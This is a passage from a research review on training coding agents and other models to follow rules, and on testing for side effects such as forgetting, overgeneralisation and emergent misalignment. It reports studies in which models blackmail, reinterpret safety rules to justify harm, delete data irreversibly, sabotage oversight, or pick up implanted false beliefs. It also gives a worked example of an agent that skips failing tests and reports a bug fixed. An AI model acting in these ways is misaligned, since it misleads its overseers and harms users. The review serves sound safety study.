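The second row follows the SFT stage of deliberative alignment. Adding documents helped Qwen2.5 a great deal. For Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the conversations, and the documents added only 3 points in the repeated measurement. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero without any documents. Documents therefore seem most useful when good examples are scarce.

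### Which specifications worked best

Li and colleagues also compared three specifications that contained the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many detailed subrules. The two longer versions were equal in length, and all three used the same amount of training data.

The versions with subrules and with explanations both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing one failure, where the model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

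This is probably the fairest comparison of rules with reasons, and it only partly supports the idea that reasons work better. Adding detail also produced much of the improvement over bare rules. A team could reasonably include both reasons and detail, for instance by explaining why the test comes first and listing what to do when the test suite is slow.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which reports on training Gemini 3 Flash with similar methods, also favours fuller documents. The best document explained how to trade one trait off against another and when not to apply a trait. The team suspects that short lists of traits led to training text that forced a trait into conversations where it didn't belong, but it did not test this separately.

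### Rules without examples, and examples that conflict

Baines and colleagues also tested midtraining in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A model could learn either to choose the cheapest crew or to follow a charter whose rules ignored price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the right one under the charter. In later cases where the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

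They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, after which the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. A model midtrained to maximise profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and the same share of conflicting examples cut this to 46%.

A similar weakness appeared in the email-agent test, though midtraining still helped. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5's rate of misconduct rose from 6% to 31%. Without midtraining, it was 65%. At 20%, the midtrained model had lost all its improvement.

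Another experiment tested whether models could learn rules from documents when the fine-tuning examples didn't cover those rules. The charter had seven clauses, and the examples covered five. Midtraining on the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

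After midtraining on documents about an invented version of Python, GLM-4.5-Air used four of the language's unusual features in 75% of the relevant problems. Fine-tuning it on code that used four other features, but not these, lowered the rate to 50%. Training a model on examples of only some of its rules may therefore make it follow the rest less often.

These experiments provide more evidence about rules than about reasons. The charter's clauses were fairly arbitrary, including a tie-break by registry number, and the documents described the clerk's aim as applying the charter exactly. Nobody could derive a missing clause from that aim. A model might do better with a rule such as "don't delete a failing test to hide a bug", which follows from principles it already knows.

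### What survived further training

Developers often follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning, which could undo it. Kutasov and colleagues tested four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku. One had trained only on general chat and agent data. The other three had first trained on documents about the constitution, then on general data, examples of avoiding harm, or answers to questions about the model's values. All four then had reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. The benefits of the constitution documents and the high-quality chat data persisted, and combining them with reinforcement learning gave the best final model.

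That result is encouraging, but the later training pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a harder test from March 2026. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 fictional accounts of AIs choosing well, and another copy of it on accounts of AIs choosing badly. Both then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

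The copies still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. They showed no consistent difference in more realistic chats, and on agent tasks neither copy differed clearly from a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. This result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the documents described AIs in general rather than a specification for this model. But it shows that 340 million tokens of stories about good behaviour can have very little effect on an agent.

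Ordinary SFT can also weaken a trained behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took two of the Qwen3 models released by Li and colleagues and trained them further on harmless, unrelated conversations. At its worst point, the model that had only been fine-tuned lost 88% of its improvement in the agent tests, while the midtrained model lost 39%. They ran each version once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

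### How much of the gain comes from reasons

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn why an action is right, and that examples of the action are often not enough. Their best evidence is the drop from 15% to 3%, because the assistant behaved correctly in both sets of transcripts. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since they got similar results in a subset of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set.

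But the temporary instructions changed more than the reasons. They also called for openness, deference to people and respect for rules, and any of these could have altered the tone or the small decisions in a transcript. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes experiments that generated agent trajectories with prompts calling for harmful actions, then removed those actions. Models trained on the remaining data still became misaligned. The prompts had apparently affected other parts of the trajectories, perhaps the choice of tools or the order in which the agent used them. Good instructions could affect transcripts in similar ways.

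The effect of the rewriting step is even harder to interpret. Rewriting cut misconduct from 19% to 1%, but the copy of Claude that did it had the constitution in view and could have improved the advice, its accuracy and its style as well as the reasons. Google DeepMind also found that rewriting seemed to be the most important stage. Both results show that careful revision helps, even if the reasons turn out not to be the cause.

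De la Fuente and Conmy ran a more controlled test with a trivial behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. They trained Qwen3-4B on boxed answers to mathematics questions and tested it on other subjects.

| Sentence added to each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in a box" (paraphrased) | 94.5% |
| A neutral remark about a larger set of problems | 62.5% |

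De la Fuente and Conmy call the added sentence a reason, but it only states the rule and how widely it applies. The model also learned to write the sentence, and a box naturally followed from it. Oddly, a remark that didn't mention boxes had more than half the effect, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Studies of reasons therefore need a control with irrelevant text, as on-policy distillation does.

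Another of their experiments came closer to isolating the effect of the reasons. They trained two models on advice involving animals, with the same recommendations but different reasons. The first model's training text cited concern for the animals' suffering, and the second's cited practical grounds. The first model showed more concern for animals on new questions. However, the judge scored how much concern the answers expressed, and only the first model had trained on text full of such concern. A test of what the model does when an animal's welfare is at stake would be more convincing.

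Overall, the evidence favours training on examples with explanations over training on examples alone. The evidence that the explanations help because the model applies them to new cases is much weaker.

### Reciting a constitution without acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorise the constitution and still ignore it. The experimental models that recalled more of it also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the content. But the models had also trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve both recall and behaviour without one causing the other.

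They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did this. A model can evidently learn a lot about a character without fully treating it as a description of itself.

Other experiments show more clearly that a model can know its rules without following them. Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. In the trading world, the model that had switched to the cheapest crew after training with 2% conflicting examples still endorsed the charter in chats about as often as before. When Baines and colleagues trained a related model with reinforcement learning, it sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but then picked the cheapest crew.

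A team therefore needs to score whether a model follows a rule separately from whether it gives the right reason for it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) does this with grading instructions that cover whether an answer followed each rule and, if the user asked why, whether the model gave the constitution's own reason.

### Applying this to the coding agent

The rule about failing tests exists because the error message shows where to look, and a test that fails before an edit and passes afterwards is good evidence that the edit worked. A team could show a model the rule and its purpose, then have the model add this reasoning to its trajectories. The model should rewrite only the explanations, because the trajectories contain real test output. If it changes an action, the team has to run the task again from that point.

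As with unexplained trajectories, the examples should include cases where the agent rightly skips the test. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but the resulting model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Each training example was sensible, but together they taught the model to ask every time.

Finally, the team should search the rest of its fine-tuning data for trajectories that edit first. General coding data probably contains many, and in the trading experiments a 2% share of conflicting examples was enough to reverse what the model had learned from the documents.

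## Testing for the new default and for damage elsewhere

After training the rule about failing tests into its coding agent, a team can give the agent ordinary bug reports without the rule and count how often it runs the test first. An agent can do well on that count and still be worse to work with than before. It may run tests for spelling corrections, keep running them after a user asks it not to, or have lost abilities unrelated to testing.

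### Five tests for one rule

Both the untrained and the trained model should take the same five tests:

1. **Rule absent.** The agent gets bug reports from the kinds of project in the training data, and the prompt doesn't mention testing.
2. **Rule present.** It gets the same bug reports with the rule in its prompt. The untrained model's result is needed to calculate the retained gain, and the trained model's result shows whether it still responds to written rules.
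3. **New tasks.** The projects, programming languages and kinds of fault are all missing from the training data, and so is the rule from the prompt.
4. **Rule out of place.** The tasks look like bug fixes, but a sensible programmer wouldn't start with a test. Examples are a typing error in a message or a test suite that takes three hours.
5. **Rule overridden.** The bug reports from the first test come with an instruction such as "Don't run any tests today, because the test database is down."

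The table gives invented results for 200 attempts per test and model. Each entry is the number of attempts in which the agent ran the test first.

| Test | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Rule absent | 20 (10%) | 118 (59%) |
| 2. Rule present | 160 (80%) | 168 (84%) |
| 3. New tasks | 18 (9%) | 92 (46%) |
| 4. Rule out of place | 6 (3%) | 104 (52%) |
| 5. Rule overridden | 2 (1%) | 36 (18%) |

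On the first test, training raised the rate by 49 points. The standard error of a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n attempts, is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

which is 0.041 here. The 95% confidence interval is 0.49 ± 1.96 × 0.041, or 41 to 57 points, so luck can't explain the change. The retained gain is 0.70 as before, with an interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.81.

These intervals assume 200 independent attempts. If the team used 40 bugs and ran each one five times, attempts at the same bug would tend to have similar results. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the interval for the difference widens to 35–63 points. It is therefore better to add more bugs than more attempts at each bug. Neither interval includes variation between training runs, which can't be measured without a second run.

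The trained agent passes the first test but fails the fourth. It starts with a test in 59% of the cases where it should and 52% of those where it shouldn't, a difference small enough to be chance. It has apparently learned to start with a test whatever the task is, as it would if every example in its training data started that way. Running the fourth test on the untrained model with the rule in its prompt would show whether the rule's wording is partly responsible.

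The fifth result is also a failure, since the agent ignores a direct instruction in nearly one attempt in five. The model that learned business policies from training had a similar problem, completing at most a quarter of requests when its prompt amended those policies. A team should decide what it will tolerate before it sees the results, for example a failure rate no more than 5 percentage points above the untrained model's on the fourth and fifth tests. Even if an agent passes 200 independent attempts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1.5%.

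### Harm that the target cases don't reveal

The fourth test depends on well-chosen tasks. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which presents a memory system for language agents, uses pairs of tasks to test whether a correction learned on the first helps or harms performance on the second. In one of its four conditions, the second task looks like the first but lacks something that the correction depends on. For the coding agent, the pair could be two reports about the same discount function, one with a quick failing test and one whose only test takes three hours.

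*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) suggests other cases to include. It examined tasks that coding agents solved without stored experience but failed with it. Some agents applied good practice where it didn't fit the task. Others ran superficial checks, took them as proof that the work was right, and missed parts of the specification. A habit of running one test first could cause the same problem if the agent stops once that test passes.

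Average scores can hide this kind of harm. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) built five versions of a system that stores users' corrections and adds them to an agent's prompt, and tested each on 71 scenarios. One scenario checks for negative transfer, in which a lesson does harm in a case it wasn't meant for.

| Memory system | Average over all scenarios | Negative-transfer scenario |
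| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 100% |
| First version | 55% | 40% |
| Second | 63% | 0% |
| Third | 70% | 0% |
| Fourth | 82% | 0% |
| Fifth | 95% | 100% |

Over the first four versions, the average rose steadily while the agent got worse at something it had done perfectly without any memory. Vahdat and Vaezipoor warn that tests built around a lesson's intended cases can miss this harm, and recommend comparing every result with an agent that has no memory. Their evidence for this comes from one scenario with five runs per version, and the corrections were in the prompt, not the weights. But the argument applies at least as strongly to weights, because a trained habit is present in every session.

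*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to report how often a lesson does harm as well as the average gain, and to check unrelated tasks whenever learning changes the weights. The simplest way to find harm is to compare the trained and untrained agents task by task. Suppose that, out of 200 bugs, the trained agent fixes 30 that the untrained one couldn't, but fails on 18 that the untrained one fixed. The success rate rises by 6 points, which could still be chance. The 18 new failures are worth examining either way, because they may share a cause.

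Someone should also read the trajectories. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on demonstrations with the skill removed, models still referred to the missing skill in 12.2% to 46.0% of test trajectories. An agent that cites instructions it wasn't given will confuse users even if it does the right thing.

### How deep the change goes

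A model may follow a rule in familiar situations but drop it as soon as someone questions it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests for a similar problem with facts. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down an offer to join a rival league, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared a persuasive prompt, a technique that edits specific weights, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim.

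The first group of tests measured whether models applied the claim to related tasks. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks mentioned the claim. Models that had learned it from documents or from a prompt usually acted on it, except when it was absurd. Editing specific weights to teach the claim worked poorly.

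The second group of tests challenged the model on the claim. One prompt began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense. In another test, the model had to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim. In a third, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on documents kept most of theirs. These models gave up absurd claims more easily. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

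Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six of the claims and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, but the longer reasoning rarely changed its answers.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes mostly classed the implanted claims as true. Stricter probes, trained to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, detected all but the most plausible falsehoods. That doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods they detected, because the probes may have picked up other traces left by the synthetic documents.

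Slocum and colleagues tested facts, not norms. Their probes have no obvious counterpart for a working habit, because a habit is neither true nor false, but their other tests adapt well. A team could check whether the habit carries over by asking the agent to write a guide for new contributors, or a script that handles incoming bug reports, and seeing whether the test comes before the edit. The team could check whether the habit survives a challenge by having a simulated colleague argue over several messages that testing first wastes time.

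However, holding up under challenge is a good sign in a true belief but can be a fault in a habit. An agent trained to test first should keep doing so when a colleague merely grumbles, but stop when the person in charge tells it to. The team therefore has to write down the right response to each challenge in advance, or it may mistake disobedience for a deeply learned habit.

The experiments also showed a lesson spreading too far. Models brought up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions unless training included two precautions: starting each synthetic document with a marker excluded from the loss, and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

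### Forgetting

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the lesson. Every task uses the same weights, so a change that helps with one can hurt another, as happened when the small network learned about the penguin. Researchers call a severe loss like this catastrophic forgetting.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured damage to other abilities in Qwen2.5-7B after training on science questions, tool use or medical questions. They compared SFT on worked examples with a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher sees a worked example for each question and the student doesn't. The last two columns give the score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, and the average score on six general benchmarks, including IFEval.

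| Training | New task | IFEval | Six benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1 / 42.9 / 30.1 | 74.3 | 65.5 |
| Science, SFT | 66.2 | 35.3 | 53.4 |
| Science, self-distillation | 70.2 | 66.8 | 64.5 |
| Tool use, SFT | 63.2 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 70.6 | 71.9 | 65.4 |
| Medicine, SFT | 35.5 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Medicine, self-distillation | 40.2 | 72.3 | 65.4 |

(The first row gives the untrained scores for science, tool use and medicine in that order.)

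SFT on science questions lowered the model's scores by 12 points on average, but its IFEval score fell by 39. For an agent that still has to follow a playbook, that loss outweighs the benefit of the training, and a team that looked only at the average would underestimate it. With self-distillation, the model learned each task better and its other scores fell far less, although its IFEval score still dropped 7.5 points after the science training.

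This is probably because self-distillation requires a smaller change to the model. On the tool-use task, the teacher's outputs differed from the untrained model's by 0.68 nats, and the SFT-trained model's by 1.26 nats. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) makes this argument theoretically. In its simplified model of reasoning, SFT forces the student onto the teacher's solution path and overwrites old paths that conflict with it, while self-distillation makes local changes that leave working paths in place.

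When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on all three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with SFT it lost each skill soon after training moved to the next task. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from the examples in its prompt to be a good teacher. Students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher that had a text in its prompt. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

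The comparison probably overstates the damage from distilling a playbook off-policy. The worked examples for the science task came from GPT-4o, while a team would often use its own model as the teacher, whose text is closer to what the student already writes. But Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports that even SFT on Qwen3-32B's own samples lowered that model's instruction-following score. The article suggests this happens because every batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, and the small errors add up.

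The same article describes how Thinking Machines repaired a Qwen3-8B model it had trained on internal company documents. The repair stage used on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and included no company documents.

| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the company | Instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
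| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Most of the protection came from mixing in chat data that the original model had written. Distillation then recovered 4 of the 6 points still missing, and the model kept all of its new knowledge. Thinking Machines also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of all of them, but the model learned less and still forgot.

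Shenfeld and colleagues tried the same repair after SFT, and it recovered between 38% and 62% of the points lost on IFEval. Limiting the damage during training therefore seems wiser than relying on a repair afterwards. The repair could also undo a newly trained habit, because the original model is the one that edited first. The team should leave bug reports out of the repair prompts and repeat the five tests when the repair ends.

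General benchmarks don't cover everything an agent needs, so the damage tests should also include harmful requests it should refuse and tasks for which it must load a skill. Liu and colleagues found that training could stop a model from calling skills it needed. The team has to keep these tasks out of the training data, because training on near-copies of a test can raise the score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

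### Losing the habit of doubt

Some damage affects how a model reasons. A reasoning model working on a hard problem often writes things like "Wait, is that correct?" and rechecks its steps. A teacher that has the solution in its prompt has little reason to do this. A student that learns from such a teacher becomes confident too, but won't have the solution when it works alone.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts how often ten markers of doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", appear in a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 difficult mathematics problems. The answers averaged 182.5 markers and 13,054 tokens without help, but 8.8 markers and 1,873 tokens when the prompt included a full solution.

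They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 800 correct answers, either unaided or written with the solution in view. Training on the unaided answers lowered the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on the others lowered it to 20.2%. A filter for correctness would not have caught the problem, because both sets contained only correct answers.

Those two sets also differed greatly in length. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, describes a more direct test. Five models were told not to express doubt and solved problems without seeing any solutions. Each then trained on 800 of its own correct answers. All five got worse on AIME 2024. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, or from 24 of the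 30 problems to 13. Some of the smaller models lost only two problems, so their individual results mean little. Keeping only correct answers may also have favoured easier problems, because the models had to solve them without expressing doubt.

Other experiments support the idea that writing down doubt matters. When Kim and colleagues cut failed attempts short and added a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?", models recovered the right answer in about 15% of cases. Near the end of an attempt, letting the model continue without such a sentence almost never led to the right answer. In the later paper, reinforcement learning that penalised markers of doubt made answers shorter and less accurate. A model can only build on what it has written, so an unwritten doubt can't easily change its next step. However, most doubts are false alarms, and only about a quarter of those raised without a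 visible error came on a wrong path.

The effect doesn't always appear. With chemistry questions, tool use and programming problems, self-distillation has made models both more accurate and briefer. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of problems. The chemistry set had six main types of problem, and the programming set used the same 131 problems for training and testing. When they used self-distillation on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, the model also scored well on those problems, but the fewer it trained on, the worse it did on unfamiliar ones. So the good results in other fields don't rule out harm that nobody tested for.

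Reducing doubt can also improve a model that doubts too much. Hao and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on competition mathematics by distilling from a teacher instructed to reason briefly. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made the same model express less doubt, while its scores on unfamiliar problems stayed largely stable. Training probably starts to do harm when it removes useful doubts along with unfounded ones.

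Kim and colleagues tried several remedies for on-policy self-distillation, and none fully worked:

- **Showing the teacher less.** Giving it the final write-up without the reasoning behind it reduced the loss, but models still ended up below their starting scores on unfamiliar problems.
- **Fixing the teacher's weights.** This did better than updating the teacher slowly, because an updated teacher grows more confident along with its student. Shenfeld and colleagues found the opposite on their tasks, where a frozen teacher held the student back.
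- **Asking the teacher to express uncertainty.** The number of markers rose from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below 182.5, and scores improved only slightly.
- **Lowering the learning rate.** The decline took longer but ended in the same place.

A coding agent may be at less risk, since a failing test can expose an error the agent didn't suspect. Kim and colleagues expect tool feedback to reduce the need for written doubt, but they haven't tested this. The risk also depends on what the teacher is given, because a record of earlier attempts may contain the fix for a particular bug, whereas the rule about failing tests doesn't indicate where the bug is. A team that distils such records should compare the agent's accuracy and its expressions of doubt on hard, unfamiliar bugs before and after training. Some of those bugs should have tests that pass despite the fault, so that the agent can find it only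 by questioning a passing result.

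## When a wrong lesson has been trained in

Suppose one of the web shop's tests contacts an outside payment service that is often slow. The test fails three times during an unrelated repair, so the coding agent marks it as skipped, finishes the job and writes a lesson: "If a test keeps failing, skip it." With this lesson in its prompt, the agent completes more tasks, because the project's score ignores skipped tests. The team sees the improvement and distils the lesson into the model. A month later, a customer reports a wrong total. The agent runs the relevant test, which fails twice, then skips it and reports that the bug is fixed.

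The team now has to work out what is wrong with the lesson, what else the training changed, and how to undo it.

### Four faults with the same symptom

A skipped test can come from any of four faults, and each needs different training data to correct it.

| Fault | In the example | What the new data need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lesson is false | Skipping never helped, and the score hid this | No trace of the lesson |
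| The lesson is out of date | The payment service used to be unreliable, but the shop has replaced it | Trajectories from the current project |
| The lesson is applied too widely | Skipping suits tests that depend on an outside service, but not tests of the shop's own code | Both kinds of test, handled differently |
| The lesson is sound, but its demonstrations carry a bad habit | The playbook says "rerun a failing test before you trust it", but the teacher also tends to skip tests | Trajectories from another teacher |

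A model trained on good advice can apply it where it is wrong. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a student model on trajectories from a teacher that favored reversible actions, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it. They then tested the student on tasks where deletion was correct, such as removing a confirmed botnet account as policy required. The student took a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the untrained model.

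The team can find the first three faults by checking the lesson against the project. A habit in the demonstrations is harder to find, because every line of the playbook may be correct.

### Habits that survive a word filter

The main experiment by Dang and colleagues tested whether an agent could pick up a destructive habit from trajectories that never show it:

1. They fine-tuned a teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right answer.
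2. The teacher produced 400 trajectories on safe tasks, such as listing files and writing reports.
3. A filter discarded every trajectory that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, including "delete", "purge" and "wipe".
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on what was left.
5. This student then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had broken the terms of service. It could delete the account, but also suspend it or flag it for review.

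The table shows how often each agent chose a destructive action first when it only had to write a plan, and how often it irreversibly destroyed something when the software carried out its actions.

| Agent | Destructive plan | Something destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to use reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
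| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Part of the rise in destructive plans occurred because all the students, even those of harmless teachers, had learned to commit to one action immediately, and that action was sometimes destructive. When agents could look up files and policies first, the students of harmless teachers mostly returned to normal, but the deleting teacher's student did not. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since three training runs gave destructive plan rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

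A second filter, a language model asked to flag any hint of destruction, removed only one of 1,200 trajectories, and the habit still transferred. Nobody knows how. The deleting teacher's plans were unusually short, but so were those of the harmless teachers. The word filter had removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's trajectories, so the selection of remaining tasks may itself have carried information. The student's scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

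Removing every trajectory containing the word "skip" may therefore not remove the coding agent's habit. If the team suspects that the habit came from the teacher, it should test the teacher on ambiguous cases and generate new trajectories with a different teacher.

### How far a narrow lesson can spread

Training on one kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about other subjects (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

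Neither of the two control models became broadly misaligned in the original tests. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but the users in its training data asked for that code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The misaligned model apparently learned something from the deception as well as from the faulty code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports a 14-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining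 coherent, and found the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters.

The closest case to an agent learning to skip tests is a model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment evaluation, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. An agent that learns to skip tests may therefore be more likely to misreport its work than to recommend crimes such as bank robbery.

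Harmless data can also cause this spread. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on obsolete names for American birds from an 1838 book made it answer unrelated questions like someone from the nineteenth century. This is the closest evidence on out-of-date lessons. A model trained on an old software library's conventions might also pick up other outdated practices, although the experiment didn't test this.

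Something similar happened in released products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One cause was training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded such metaphors. The habit then appeared outside that personality, perhaps because later training reused some of the outputs.

### When the spread occurs

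Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas. They found that a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters became stronger in the misaligned models. Amplifying this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, a model learns many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice.

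Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is more local than this suggests. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the data, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity before fine-tuning helps predict which questions will be affected. This account and the persona account can both be partly right, since a persona could become stronger mainly on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

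Mixing in good data can confine the spread to even fewer contexts, making it harder to notice. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. A GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code written for teaching still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt was about preparing class materials.

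### Is the danger overstated?

A wrong line in a playbook also does harm, starting immediately, and it can affect behaviour beyond its subject. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, strategies for ordinary bug fixing made a coding agent refuse far fewer harmful requests. Bad text can also last a long time if nobody looks for it. The main difference is in correcting the error once someone has found it. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that changes to weights, unlike edits to text, can't be rolled back precisely.

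A second argument is that a rare mistake will disappear among thousands of good examples, and sometimes it does. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on data that was half harmful advice and half ordinary chat, and only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data before misalignment appeared.

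But good examples can also strengthen a bad lesson, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, still answered in English. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction to the training data, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. This is a form of context distillation, because the teacher got its behaviour from a prompt.

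Their explanation is that the first student couldn't tell whether German went with number lists or with Michael. It mostly linked German to the lists, which don't appear in ordinary conversation. The additional lists ruled out that link and left Michael. A simple regression model expresses this as

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where L is the share of the teacher's behaviour that the student shows to Michael, nₚ is the number of bad examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q is how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task or to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

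| Bad examples | Clean examples | Similarity | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | None | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

Dilution protects a model if there are few bad examples or if the clean data is unrelated. In the real experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 bad examples to learn the habit, and replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect. The formula doesn't explain why another model, Gemma, learned the habit from 50,000 bad examples alone.

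A team training a coding agent is in the riskier position, because its clean data consists of other bug fixes. If all the skipped tests come from the web shop, the agent may learn to skip tests only in projects that resemble the shop. The number-list experiment doesn't match this case exactly, because the agent could learn the habit from trajectories with visibly skipped tests, even without clean data. Still, an evaluation on unfamiliar projects could miss a habit tied to the shop.

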